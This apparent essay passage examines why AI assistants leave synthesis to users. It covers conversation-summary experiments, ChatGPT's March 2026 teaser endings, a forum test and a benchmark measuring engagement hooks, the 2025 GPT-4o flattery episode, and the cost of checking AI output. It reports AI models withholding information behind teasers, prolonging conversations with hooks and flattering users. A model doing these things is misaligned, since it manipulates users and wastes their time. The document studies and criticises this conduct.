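Li and colleagues also examined whether the assistant's own replies cause the trouble. They replaced every earlier reply in finished conversations with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model generate only the final answer again. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this fixed 303 of 595 failures but spoiled 195 of 1,329 successes. Removing the replies helped with choosing software commands and hurt with writing code. Some of these changes may be chance, since a model can answer differently each time it runs, but a smaller experiment that allowed for this also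 found a benefit from removing old replies. Earlier replies evidently contain both clutter and useful work, so it would be better to select what still matters than to delete them all.

*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) found a similar decline in real threads where patients asked a medical question and then followed up. GPT-5's answers scored 75.2 out of 100 on the first question and 59.0 by the third. Follow-up questions may just be harder, so the drop may not reflect a failure to combine information. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that document search did not remove the problem either, since models were less accurate on requests given in pieces with every search method it tested.

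Training can reduce the losses. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2026) describes a method that rewards a model for holding back when it does not yet know enough to answer. The method raised performance from 62.6% to 75.1% on the test in which instructions arrive in pieces.

### Summaries written for the model

Many systems already condense conversations automatically, mainly because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a conversation or task grows too long, the system replaces the older part with a summary and the model continues from there.

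Condensing a conversation as it goes can work well. The system in *MT-OSC* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) condenses a chat four exchanges at a time, guided by examples of what to keep word for word, merge or drop. It cut the stored history by up to 72% in chats of ten exchanges, with no clear overall change in the quality of the answers. It did slightly worse on some tasks that depended on earlier content, and a generic summary tended to miss details that the system kept when guided by the examples.

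Other tests found larger losses. *LANTERN* (2026) condensed 94 conversations and measured how many of 1,894 facts survived. Ordinary summaries preserved 63%, and the best method preserved 78%. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) reports that summaries made models answer more readily but less accurately, partly because the summaries stated uncertain things as facts. For example, a summary could turn a supplier's provisional quote into a firm price.

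A summary can omit a person's instructions while the work continues smoothly. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents, which carry out long tasks largely on their own. Starting to summarize earlier or later made little difference to the scores of the models that could take in the most text. But on one programming task with three rules against cheating, an average of about one rule was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth.

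The agents could reread their files to recover their progress, but the rules existed only in the conversation. In records of real people working with coding agents, summaries dropped instructions about how to work, or what to leave alone, about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. Someone who has told an agent not to change a file may have to say so again, and may not know that the instruction was lost.

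Even a perfect summary of this kind would not consolidate the replies for the user, because Singh and colleagues' system changes only what the model reads. The manager would still have a dozen replies on the screen, including both prices for the same supplier.

### What OpenAI changed in 2026

OpenAI acknowledged some of these faults when it announced a new ChatGPT model on 3 March. Earlier answers, it wrote in *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), could rely too heavily on web results and turn into "long lists of links or loosely connected information". The company says the new model does more to connect web results with its existing knowledge and puts the most important information first.

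The announcement includes sample answers from the old and new models. Asked about the biggest signing of the latest baseball off-season, the old model described one from the year before, while the new one named the right player in its opening lines. Users no longer have to discover that error themselves. But the new answer is still long and full of bullet points, and it mentions the gap between rich and poor teams in two sections and again in its closing list. Asked why someone can't find love in San Francisco, the old model gave six numbered points and the new one gave nine. OpenAI chose these examples, so excess length was evidently not its main target in March.

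OpenAI addressed length more directly on 28 May, with an update to GPT-5.5 Instant that its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe as giving "fewer overly long or bullet-heavy responses". OpenAI said another update, on 24 June, made the model better at carrying context forward over several messages, covering all of a user's requirements, and adapting to new ones instead of repeating its original approach. The problems this update targeted are close to those Laban and colleagues had measured a year earlier.

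OpenAI gives no figures for any of these changes, so it is unclear how much work they save. But the changes show that the company treated long, loosely connected answers as a fault, and the training experiments suggest that such faults can be reduced without making answers worse.

Some of the other new features help people do the synthesis themselves. Since 8 June, ChatGPT on the web has been able to add a table of contents to conversations of more than five responses, which makes an old reply easier to find but does not reconcile it with a newer one. The version of GPT-6 introduced on 7 October can choose to present an answer as a side-by-side comparison, which is what the manager needs. Since 29 September, some paying customers have also been able to have ChatGPT consolidate a conversation into a Page, a document that they and ChatGPT can edit, but they have to ask for it.

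## Whether the pursuit of engagement is the cause

Preference training lengthens answers whether or not anyone wants longer conversations. The second premise, that assistants leave synthesis to users because companies gain when people keep sending messages, is a stronger claim. The best-known evidence for it comes from March 2026, when many ChatGPT answers ended by hinting at something better and inviting the user to ask for it. But an assistant can invite another message for several reasons, and only some involve unfinished work.

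### Questions, offers, teasers and withheld answers

Suppose the manager has asked for a comparison of the three payroll suppliers. The reply could prompt another message in any of these ways:

| What the assistant does | Example | Has it left its work undone? |
|---|---|---|
| Asks a clarifying question, because it needs a fact it doesn't have | "How many of your staff work part-time?" | No, if the answer could change the recommendation |
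| Makes a proactive offer, meaning an unrequested offer of further related work | After a full comparison, "I can also draft a letter to your current supplier" | No |
| Adds a teaser, which hints at useful information while holding it back | "One of these suppliers charges a fee that most firms miss" | Yes, if there is such a fee, because it belongs in the comparison |
| Withholds part of the answer | It compares two suppliers and waits for the manager to ask about the third | Yes |

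Each of these adds a turn, so anyone who only counts turns cannot tell them apart. A clarifying question may save turns later, since models that guess too early tend to stick with their guesses.

TechRadar's *I got tired of ChatGPT trying to bait me with follow-up questions* describes a complete answer followed by an offer. Its writer, an editor, asked ChatGPT what a heart valve replacement is and got a clear explanation with images. ChatGPT then offered to explain what the operation feels like, how risky it is, what the survival rates are and which famous people have had it, adding that "there are quite a few". The editor spent the next half hour reading about Arnold Schwarzenegger, Mick Jagger and Bill Clinton.

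The offer took up half an hour of the editor's time, but ChatGPT had not left any synthesis undone. The question was what the operation is, and the editor said the answer contained everything needed. If ChatGPT had covered the four extra topics unasked, the editor would have had a longer answer to condense.

For a patient deciding whether to have the operation, the risks and survival rates would be part of the answer, and an assistant that only offered them in the same closing list would be withholding them. An offer therefore doesn't prove that an assistant withheld work unless we also know what the person asked and why.

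Another report from that month, AI Productivity's *ChatGPT Now Withholds Answers to Bait Users Into Follow-Up Prompts*, describes a case closer to withholding. A Reddit user asked for cars that met certain requirements. ChatGPT gave a list, then mentioned "three even better cars for your needs" that the user could see by asking. If those cars existed, they belonged in the list. However, a language model writes its answer a small piece at a time, so it can write that there are three better cars before it has picked any, in which case it withheld nothing. Either way, the user has to ask again and compare the new cars with the old ones.

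### What happened in March 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant, ChatGPT's most-used model, on 3 March and GPT-5.4 Thinking on 5 March. On 7 March, ChatGPT users on Reddit were sharing examples of the new closing lines. MediaCat's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait* quotes several, including an answer about a layered haircut that ended by mentioning "one very specific mistake stylists make" that could ruin it. Others promised a "life changing hack" or a "foolproof method" that fashion photographers use.

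Some users said the promised information never came or did not exist. Within two days, people had posted several guides on how to make ChatGPT stop. OpenAI did not respond when MediaCat asked for comment.

On 16 March OpenAI announced that it was changing GPT-5.3 Instant to give its follow-ups a better tone and to cut down on "teaser-style phrasing", such as "If you want…", "You'll never believe…" and "I can tell you these three things that…". In this one-sentence note, OpenAI did not explain where the phrasing came from. Its examples also mix teasers with offers. "You'll never believe…" can only introduce a teaser, but ChatGPT also used "If you want…" to begin its offer to the TechRadar editor.

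### A test without ChatGPT's instructions

Some people on Twitter suspected that the models had learned the habit from the rewards used in training. *Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon*, a forum post by a researcher about to join the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, attributes the habit to the system prompt instead. A system prompt is the standing instructions that a company places before every conversation, usually hidden from the user.

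The researcher queried the models directly, with no system prompt. The question "How can I rake my yard?" had often produced teasers on the ChatGPT website, but it produced none in 450 runs with GPT-5 series models. The researcher also ran a random selection of questions from Alpaca Eval, a standard set of test instructions, on eight models from three companies. Another model classified the 864 answers and labelled three as teasers, but the researcher read those three and disagreed.

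Proactive offers were common, however, and their frequency differed greatly between models:

| Model | Answers tested | Made a proactive offer | Only answered or asked for clarification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95 | 6.3% | 91.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 135 | 6.7% | 87.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67 | 16.4% | 65.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42 | 16.7% | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33 | 18.2% | 63.6% |
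| GPT-5.3 Chat | 126 | 19.0% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 165 | 57.0% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 201 | 70.6% | 27.4% |

The absence of teasers is stronger evidence for some models than for others. None appeared in 450 runs of the raking question, so the true rate for that question is probably below 0.7%. Claude Opus 4.6 gave only 33 answers, also without teasers, so its true rate could still be as high as about 9%.

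### System prompt or training

The forum post also uses timing as evidence. The teasers seemed to appear in several models on the ChatGPT website at once and then disappear from all of them. The researcher could still produce them on 16 March but not on 17 March. A company can change a system prompt in minutes, whereas retraining several models to start and then stop producing teasers would be slow. The researcher calls the evidence about when the teasers began "pretty speculative" because it is based on when people started posting about them.

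A system prompt is a plausible trigger, but a quick repair does not show where a fault began. In an earlier case, in April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter people excessively. According to OpenAI's account, quoted by the programmer Willison, the company first changed the system prompt to limit the damage and then began restoring the previous version of the model. The new prompt eased the problem within hours, even though the fault was in the updated model.

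A habit can also appear mainly under one system prompt and still come from training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, which had its own system prompt, produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, a reward used to train this personality had favoured answers with creature words. During training, the habit grew by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it.

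By those figures, a Nerdy response was about 78 times as likely as any other to mention goblins. Suppose teasers depended on ChatGPT's system prompt to the same degree and appeared in one ChatGPT answer in five. Without the prompt, they would appear in about one answer in 390. The forum test's wider set included 492 answers from OpenAI's models, so there would have been more than a one in four chance that none of them contained a teaser, even though training was part of the cause.

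The offers also give reason to doubt that the system prompt was the whole cause. GPT-5.4 mini ended most of its answers with an offer even without a system prompt, so it must have learned to do so in training. An instruction to keep conversations flowing could then have turned these offers into teasers. The forum post concedes that training may have made the behaviour easy to set off.

The test was run outside ChatGPT, so it did not include the product's actual system prompt, the user's saved memories and settings, or any experiment in which OpenAI shows different versions to different people. Each test question also started a new conversation, whereas people on the website may have been several messages in. The test therefore shows how the models behave outside ChatGPT, the product people complained about.

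The test is also not evidence of motive. If someone at OpenAI wrote an instruction that produced teasers, they may have wanted to raise usage, or they may have wanted friendlier endings and misjudged the result. OpenAI had promoted GPT-5.3 Instant as reducing "dead ends" that interrupt the flow of conversation. A model that takes this aim too far might avoid ending a conversation at all, though OpenAI has not said that this happened.

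### Who gains from another message

Companies have reasons to want both more and fewer messages. Advertising is the clearest reason to want more, because people usually see more advertisements when they use a product more. MediaCat suggests that better retention would make ChatGPT more attractive to advertisers. It cites OpenAI figures indicating that 80% of users sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or under three a day. A month after the teaser episode, OpenAI began showing advertisements in Australia, New Zealand and Canada on its free plan and its cheap Go plan. The more expensive plans have no advertisements.

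When OpenAI added reminders to take a break during long sessions, 9to5Mac (2025) reported that the company judges success by return visits, not session length. Return visits are still a form of engagement, but a teaser mainly lengthens the current session, and it brings people back only if they like it or form a habit. Someone who gets a finished comparison in one reply may be more likely to return than someone who had to ask three times.

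Flat subscription prices give companies a reason to want fewer messages. A subscriber on the $20 Plus plan pays the same after ten messages as after a thousand, but each reply adds to OpenAI's computing costs. OpenAI limits heavy use, and people who reach their limit on GPT-5.3 Instant get a smaller model. The incentive weakens near the limits, however, because someone who keeps reaching them may move to a plan that costs $100, $200 or $500 a month.

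OpenAI also presents shorter exchanges as a benefit. It promised "less back and forth" with GPT-5.4 Thinking two days before the Reddit discussion of teasers. In May it announced that GPT-5.5 Instant "asks fewer unnecessary follow-up questions". It acted on the teasers nine days after that discussion, which would be odd if it valued extra turns above all else. But complaints can hurt retention, so a company that cared only about usage might have done the same.

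The rates of proactive offers do not match the companies' business models either. Google earns most of its revenue from advertising, but its two models made the fewest offers in the forum test. GPT-5.4 mini made offers almost four times as often as GPT-5.3 Chat, though both come from the same company. These models were running outside their companies' consumer products, and commercial pressure might show more clearly in those products. But in this comparison, the choices made for each model seem to matter more than how the company earns money.

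### How an incentive could reach a model

An incentive can affect a model's behaviour only if someone acts on it, or if training or product testing builds it in. MediaCat raises the second possibility. If people in testing replied more often to answers that ended with a hook, the process might have favoured hooks without anyone intending it.

The flattery episode of 2025 shows that something like this can happen. At the time, Fortune called the flattery a likely result of OpenAI optimising for engagement. It also quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper's guess that the company had been comparing personalities in A/B tests, which show different versions of a product to different users. OpenAI's later account, as Willison quotes it, partly supports this. The A/B tests suggested that the small number of users who tried the new model liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly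 off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

After withdrawing its GPT‑4o update, OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to revise its use of feedback and "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Users' immediate reactions had evidently helped a worse model reach the public. But liking an answer is different from sending more messages, and the fault here was flattery rather than unfinished synthesis.

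*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports experiments on companion chatbots, a different kind of product from AI assistants. Messages that resisted a user's goodbye raised later engagement up to 14 times, but they also made people more inclined to abandon the app.

### A benchmark for engagement hooks

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models for nine kinds of behaviour that could encourage unhealthy attachment to a chatbot, such as flattery and inventing a personal life. One of the nine is the engagement hook, defined as any tactic that prolongs a conversation, encourages return visits or fosters emotional dependency beyond what the user asked for. Teasers, or cliffhangers, count as hooks, but so do reminders that the assistant is always available and more warmth than the request calls for.

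The researchers started with casual opening messages from WildChat, the collection of real ChatGPT conversations. They kept messages to which ChatGPT had responded with at least one of the nine behaviours, then added rewritten versions more likely to prompt them. This produced 969 messages and 3,147 checks, about 510 of them for hooks. Each model answered without a system prompt, and Claude Opus 4.6 judged the answers.

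Claude Opus 4.6 found hooks in 49.3% of the answers it checked for them. Grok 4.7 had the lowest rate, and the highest rate was more than 50 percentage points above it. Claude Opus 4.6 used hooks in 36.3% of its own answers, and in 34.1% when it had more time to reason before answering.

The overall results for some of the main models cover all nine behaviours, so they indicate general restraint more than the use of hooks. The last column comes from a separate set of real conversations in which the problem began after the first reply. In that set, a model fails a check if any of its replies shows the behaviour.

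| Model | Checks failed, opening messages | Checks failed, longer conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 13.8% | 20.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.2% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.2% | 33.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 28.6% | 42.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.8% | 64.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 33.6% | 47.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.5% | 43.5% |
| GPT-4o | 39.9% | 37.5% |

The benchmark consists of messages that tend to provoke the behaviours, so these rates don't reflect ordinary use. The figures for hooks are also among the least certain. The share of answers judged to contain hooks was 49.3% with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge and 79.3% with GPT-5.4. The lower figure is easier to believe, since Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with human annotators on hooks 82.5% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 57.5%. Small changes in a user's wording also reversed the verdict on hooks in 14 of 36 comparisons, more often than for any other behaviour.

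Even so, the benchmark weakens the idea that system prompts explain everything. No teasers appeared in the forum test without a system prompt, but Huang and colleagues found many hooks without one. Both results can be true because the benchmark uses a broader definition and more personal conversations. Models apparently acquire some ways of prolonging a conversation before a company puts them into a product.

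Hooks were also common in real use. In the longer conversations, where ChatGPT's first reply had no problems, the researchers confirmed 273 problems in its later replies. Hooks accounted for 126 of them, more than any other behaviour.

The benchmark is weaker evidence about synthesis. About 80% of the messages concern personal development, small talk, entertainment or spirituality, and the judge checked for hooks but did not record whether the answer was complete. For example, an assistant that ends a chat about loneliness with "I'm always here" has used a hook, but the user has no replies to combine.

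High failure rates also seem avoidable for a commercial product. xAI's models went from failing 67.3% of checks with Grok 3 to 13.8% with Grok 4.7 in 19 months, while Anthropic's Opus models barely changed on opening messages between February and September 2026.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic say they want

Companies also publish descriptions of how they want their models to behave. The version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) in force during the teaser episode did not include increasing usage among the company's stated aims, which were to release models that empower people, prevent serious harm, and protect OpenAI from legal and reputational harm.

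OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, one of which is to facilitate human agency. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a warning that a model which "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people in situations they did not foresee. The model should instead consider how a user might respond to relevant information or overlooked consequences, without treating its guess about what the user would eventually decide as the user's decision.

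A teaser fails this standard because it withholds information that the assistant itself presents as relevant. The same passage also supports consolidating some information without being asked. An assistant that notices two prices for one payroll supplier should mention the conflict, which the manager may have missed, and let the manager choose the supplier.

In Anthropic's constitution, Askell and colleagues address engagement more directly. They do not want Claude to encourage engagement or reliance that goes against a person's real interests. They want people to return to Claude as they would to a trusted friend, because they get something of value, not because they feel compelled to. Mowshowitz sees a wider difference between the companies, with OpenAI relying on principles and rules of action and Anthropic on character and virtue.

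Both documents are evidence against the idea that these companies openly train their models to waste people's time. But they describe intentions, and the models do not always behave as intended. ChatGPT produced its teasers while the 2025 Model Spec was in effect, and Claude Opus 4.6 used hooks in more than a third of the relevant checks. The documents also say little about how a company weighs return visits when it chooses between two versions of a model.

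### What would establish the cause

The evidence so far shows that companies have a commercial interest in engagement, that OpenAI measures return visits, and that users' reactions in a product test once helped a faulty model reach the public. No study has shown that leaving synthesis to users increases engagement, or that a company has let its assistant do this to increase engagement.

A company could settle the first of these by randomly assigning users to different versions of its assistant. One version might end each answer when it is complete, another might add teasers, and a third might merge its earlier replies into one up-to-date reply without being asked. The company would record how many messages people sent and how many were still using the product months later.

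A study of this question would also have to measure the work left to users, including what they do in their own notes and spreadsheets, and check the final plan or decision for errors. Without these measurements, an increase in messages could mean that people were enjoying themselves, exploring a subject or struggling to get a complete answer.

Such a test would need about 40,000 people in each group to detect a rise in the share of returning users from 50% to 51%. That is a tiny fraction of the 800 million weekly users OpenAI claims for ChatGPT, but far more than most outside researchers could recruit.

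The pursuit of engagement would be a poor explanation for leaving work undone if people came back at least as often to the version that finished it. If they came back more often to the version that left them work, OpenAI would have a motive, but proving that it acted on that motive would take internal records, including the reasons for releasing one version over another, the rewards used in training, and the changes to ChatGPT's system prompt in the first half of March 2026. OpenAI examined its training rewards to explain the goblins, and a similar account of the teasers would show whether anyone had been trying to increase usage.

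## What checking AI output costs

The third premise is that the work assistants leave to their users is burdensome. Much of the burden that users report comes from checking output rather than from synthesis the assistant left undone. An assistant that merges its answers saves the user some reading and combining, but it may also make the result harder to check.

### How checking differs from making

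Karen Feigh, an engineer at Georgia Tech who studies how people work with automated systems, explains in *Catching AI’s mistakes is a mental burden* (2026) why checking can be tiring. A person checking a comparison has to decide what to look at and how, without knowing whether it contains an error, where the error might be or what form it might take. The person who writes a comparison generally knows when it is good enough, but checking has no obvious stopping point, because ten correct prices don't prove that the eleventh is correct.

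After finding an error, someone has to correct it and then check the correction, which may reveal another problem. Research that Feigh cites found that the more work a repair takes, the less likely people are to make it. Checking also gives little sense of progress because, unlike an hour of writing, an hour of checking may leave the page unchanged. Feigh counts this loss of motivation as part of the "verification burden", a term for which Feigh cites a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Information Systems.

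Checking AI output burdens some people more than others. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a paper on AI study materials in a university course, points out that checking takes knowledge of the subject, which weaker students lack by definition. It also takes time and confidence, and students with paid jobs or long commutes have less of both. The paper argues that weaker students gain most from AI when a teacher checks the material once before the class uses it, and that the gap between students widens when each must do their own checking. A manager who has never hired a payroll supplier has much the same difficulty checking AI output about them.

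People also check because they have to answer for the result. Woods (1985) described this problem in *Cognitive Technologies*, imagining a computer adviser that asks its user for data and proposes a solution, which the user can only accept or reject. The user is responsible for the outcome but may have little authority over it. Some users will look for reasons to reject every solution, while others will accept every one because the consequences of wrongly overruling the computer would be too serious. Someone who takes a problem to a human specialist usually hands over the responsibility along with the authority. With an AI assistant, the user keeps the responsibility, which is why the Danish software engineers whom Alami and colleagues interviewed had to justify the AI's code as well as verify it.

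Woods also quotes a complaint about software for designing computer chips. The program lays out almost the whole circuit, leaves five wires unconnected, and "the engineer is supposed to fix it". The engineer doesn't know why the program put everything else where it did, and so has to rethink the problem from the beginning. An assistant that does nine tenths of a comparison may therefore save much less than nine tenths of the work.

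Checking takes people less work in some fields. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) contrasts health care, where people have to verify what an AI writes, with software engineering, where automated tests can do much of the verifying. Tests do not eliminate the work, though, and one of the Danish engineers still read the results line by line.

### The accounting in minutes

Yu and colleagues divided the time for an AI-assisted task into writing the prompt, waiting for the reply and reading it. When the result has to be right, the sum needs more terms:

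time saved = time alone − (asking + reading + combining + checking + chance of error × repair)

The last term is the average time spent on repairs, including checking the corrections. If 3 in 10 answers contain an error, and each error takes 40 minutes to fix, repairs take an average of 12 minutes per answer.

Suppose the manager could compare the suppliers' contract terms in an hour without an assistant. In the invented figures below, the first column is for an assistant that replies separately on each supplier, and the second is for one that merges the replies.

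| Minutes | Separate replies | One merged answer |
|---|---|---|
| Asking | 5 | 5 |
| Reading | 10 | 4 |
| Combining | 10 | 2 |
| Checking | 15 | 20 |
| Repair, on average | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 52 | 43 |
| Saved, out of 60 | 8 | 17 |

The saving of 8 minutes is an average of two outcomes. Seven times in ten there is no error, and the manager saves 20 minutes. The other three times, the repair turns this into a loss of 20 minutes. The average also assumes that every repair works. If each repair has a 3 in 10 chance of leaving another error that takes just as long to fix, the average repair time rises from 12 minutes to about 17, and the average saving falls to about 3.

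Merging the answers saves 14 minutes of reading and combining. Checking takes 5 minutes longer because the manager can no longer see which reply a price came from. Merging would still be worthwhile unless checking took more than 29 minutes. If the assistant linked each figure to the supplier's price list, and this cut checking to 10 minutes, the saving would rise to 27 minutes.

Links don't always make an AI's answer much easier to check. *Although Powerful, it’s not Infallible* (Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha, 2026) examines how academic researchers verify what language models tell them. The obstacles included models that did not make their sources clear and answers that did not always match the sources. A link deals with the first obstacle, but the reader still has to open the page and compare it with the answer.

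The saving of 17 minutes also depends on the manager doing the check. A manager who acts on the merged answer without checking it has spent 11 minutes and appears to have saved 49. But the answer still has a 3 in 10 chance of being wrong, and the manager will now find out later, if at all. Skipping the check saves time on average unless an error discovered later wastes more than about 107 minutes. A poor choice of restaurant would probably waste less than that, but a payroll contract with the wrong price could waste far more. A tidy merged answer may also tempt people to skip the check because, as Feigh notes, people tend to find material more credible when it is easy to read.

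*Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026) is an interview study of small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria that use AI for work their clients will see. Participants compared the output of several tools, then did what the paper calls "release work" to make a draft safe to send. When a draft did not suit local conditions, they adapted it, or abandoned it if adapting it would have taken too much effort. Abandoning a draft avoids the repair, but the user still loses the time spent prompting the tools and reading and comparing their output.

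### Checks put off until later

A person can also postpone the check. *Managing Verification Debt* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) uses "verification debt" to mean the checking still needed before anyone can rely on a claim, method or result, even one that may well be correct.

On their account, putting off a check does not by itself create debt. If the manager writes down a supplier's price and marks it "not checked", nothing depends on it yet. The debt begins when the price goes into next year's budget, and it grows when the owner approves a new hire based on that budget. Correcting the price now means revisiting both the budget and the hiring decision, and by then the manager may not remember where the price came from.

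Celik and Al-Hashimi, writing about scientific research, blame the fact that AI produces material faster than experts can evaluate it. The length of an answer is a poor guide to how long evaluation will take, because a short reply may contain an assumption that takes days to investigate, and a specialist can quickly assess a long summary of familiar work.

Mathematics is an extreme case. One month after announcing an AI-generated result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, OpenAI released more than 700 further AI-generated manuscripts covering 372 families of problems. Mathematicians were still working through the first result. The new manuscripts were at different stages of verification, and some later had to be revised or withdrawn. A computer can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to judge whether the statement matches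 the problem they meant to solve.

Celik and Al-Hashimi propose a set of decision gates as a remedy. Before an important decision, someone checks the claims it depends on, and the person accountable either has the rest checked or openly accepts the risk. Between gates, people can explore freely. This is more realistic than checking everything, which they say would bring research to a halt. But it is still only a proposal, and the gates and the records that support them would also take time.

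People are likely to leave AI output unchecked when they face a deadline. *Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026) looks at hackathons, where teams build software in a short time. Some participants had a routine for checking but could not always keep to it, because they also had to build, debug and present. Checking appeared to be among the steps they were most likely to skip. Others could not check properly because they did not know the field well enough.

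### Fatigue from supervising AI

Some minutes of work are more tiring than others, a difference the accounting so far leaves out. Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,488 full-time US workers at large companies for *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*. They define "brain fry" as mental fatigue from using or supervising AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14% of those who used AI said they had experienced it. The rates in ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI* range from 26% in marketing to about 9% among managers and leaders, with 18% in software development.

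Supervising AI was the most tiring way to use it. Workers whose jobs involved a lot of supervision reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload than those whose jobs involved little. *'AI brain fry' is real* (Rogelberg, 2026) contrasts letting an AI agent complete administrative tasks with close supervision, such as reading and interpreting text that a language model has written. The manager does much this kind of reading with a dozen replies.

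A finance director in the study had been "back and forth with AI, reframing ideas, synthesizing data" and organizing the result, and in the end could not tell whether it made sense. The director had to stop and return to it the next day.

The survey also found that workers who used AI to replace routine tasks reported less burnout, though not necessarily less mental fatigue. People rated their productivity higher with two AI tools than with one, and slightly higher still with three, but lower with four or more. Among those with brain fry, 34% intended to leave their employer, compared with 25% of the rest.

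These figures call for some caution. Boston Consulting Group, which ran the study, asked workers whether they had ever felt fatigue from excessive AI use. That wording already named the cause, and because it said "ever", 14% is not the share who are exhausted on a given day. Workers with too much to do may both supervise more AI and feel more tired, so comparing workers can't easily show whether the supervision or the workload causes the fatigue. The firm also advises companies on introducing AI, and the remedies it suggests include redesigning jobs and training employees.

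*How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports less alarming results from a Gallup survey. Frequent users said they spent less time searching and writing, and most reported no change in mental effort. Both surveys may be right, since a minority can be worn out while most people notice no difference. Gallup's result also suggests that saving time on a task does not necessarily make the working day easier.

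Part of the strain may come from taking on more work, and better synthesis by the assistant would not help much with that. Rogelberg describes an eight-month study, led from the University of California, Berkeley, of a US technology company with 200 staff. The study found that AI increased employees' workloads, and that they processed more information and had less of a boundary between work and the rest of their lives.

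### When a colleague does the checking

*AI Debt*, a paper that compares unchecked AI output to a loan, notes that the person who skips a check is often not the one who bears the burden. If the manager forwards the merged comparison to the firm's owner without checking it, the manager keeps the 49 minutes. The owner has to check it without having seen the conversation, and may well need more than 20 minutes. Southern (2026), in *Shopify CEO Warns AI 'Slop Grenades' Shift Work To Coworkers*, reports that Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, has complained about people leaving unreviewed AI output of this kind to their coworkers.

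Such output is usually called workslop. In *Is AI-generated ‘workslop’ to blame for a lack of productivity gains?*, Nolan (2025) traces the term to BetterUp Labs and Stanford University's Social Media Lab, which define it as AI-generated work that "masquerades as good work" but lacks the substance to advance a task. The examples in BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions* include lengthy reports and "overly tightened summaries", so an assistant can create work for others by condensing too much or too little.

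BetterUp and Stanford surveyed 1,150 full-time US desk workers online in August and September 2025. According to BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop*, 40% had received workslop in the previous month and lost an average of 1 hour and 56 minutes to each incident, and 53% admitted sending it at least some of the time. The researchers used people's salaries to estimate the cost at $186 a month for each affected employee. For a company with 10,000 staff, 40% of them affected every month, that comes to about $8.9 million a year, which is the source of the widely quoted $9 million.

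Most of this cost would apparently have arisen without AI. In ACCA's *Stop the workslop*, an article in an accountancy magazine, the BetterUp researcher Liebscher says that the nearly two hours would have been about 20 minutes shorter, or roughly a sixth, if the sender had not used AI. If the cost is proportional to the time, AI adds about $32 a month per affected employee, or $1.5 million a year for the large company. Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) notes that people were producing poor memos and slides long before ChatGPT.

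The hours spent on rework are also workers' guesses, and The Next Web's *Harvard Business Review warns AI ‘workslop’ is rotting companies from the inside* (2026) calls their accuracy an open question. Recipients may be wrong about which work came from an AI.

Several firms have since published surveys that cover checking and repairing one's own AI output as well as other people's. Tech Newsday's *Survey shows workers spend up to 4.5 hours a week* (2026) reports Zapier's survey, and Accounting Today's *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI* reports those by Workday, Foxit and Sage.

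| Firm | What it sells | Who answered | What they reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zapier | Automation software | More than 1,100 US business users of AI | 58% spend at least 3 hours a week revising or redoing AI output |
| Workday | Personnel and finance software | Employees | Rework takes up about 37% of the time AI saves |
| Foxit | Document software | Users in the US and UK, apart from executives | AI saves 3.6 hours a week, and reviewing takes 3 hours 50 minutes |
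| Sage | Accounting software | Finance professionals | 48% spend at least 15 hours a week on verification |

Foxit's figures imply that these users lose 14 minutes a week. But if people had already subtracted reviewing time when they estimated the time saved, this calculation counts it twice. Sage found that 19% of finance professionals spend more than 30 hours a week on verification. That is three quarters of a 40-hour week, so the figure may include checking they did before they had AI.

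Some measures are too vague to use. Zety's *Rise of Workslop Report* states that 66% of workers spend "up to 6 hours or more" a week correcting workslop, which could mean any number of hours.

The firms also stand to gain from the problem they describe. BetterUp's summary of its survey ends by presenting its own platform as the way to turn AI into better performance. In ITPro's *Workers are wasting half a day each week fixing AI ‘workslop’*, Zapier's spokesperson recommends training, context and "orchestration tools", which Zapier sells. These firms had reason to ask about cleaning up AI output and to choose the most striking figures, though that doesn't make the respondents' answers false.

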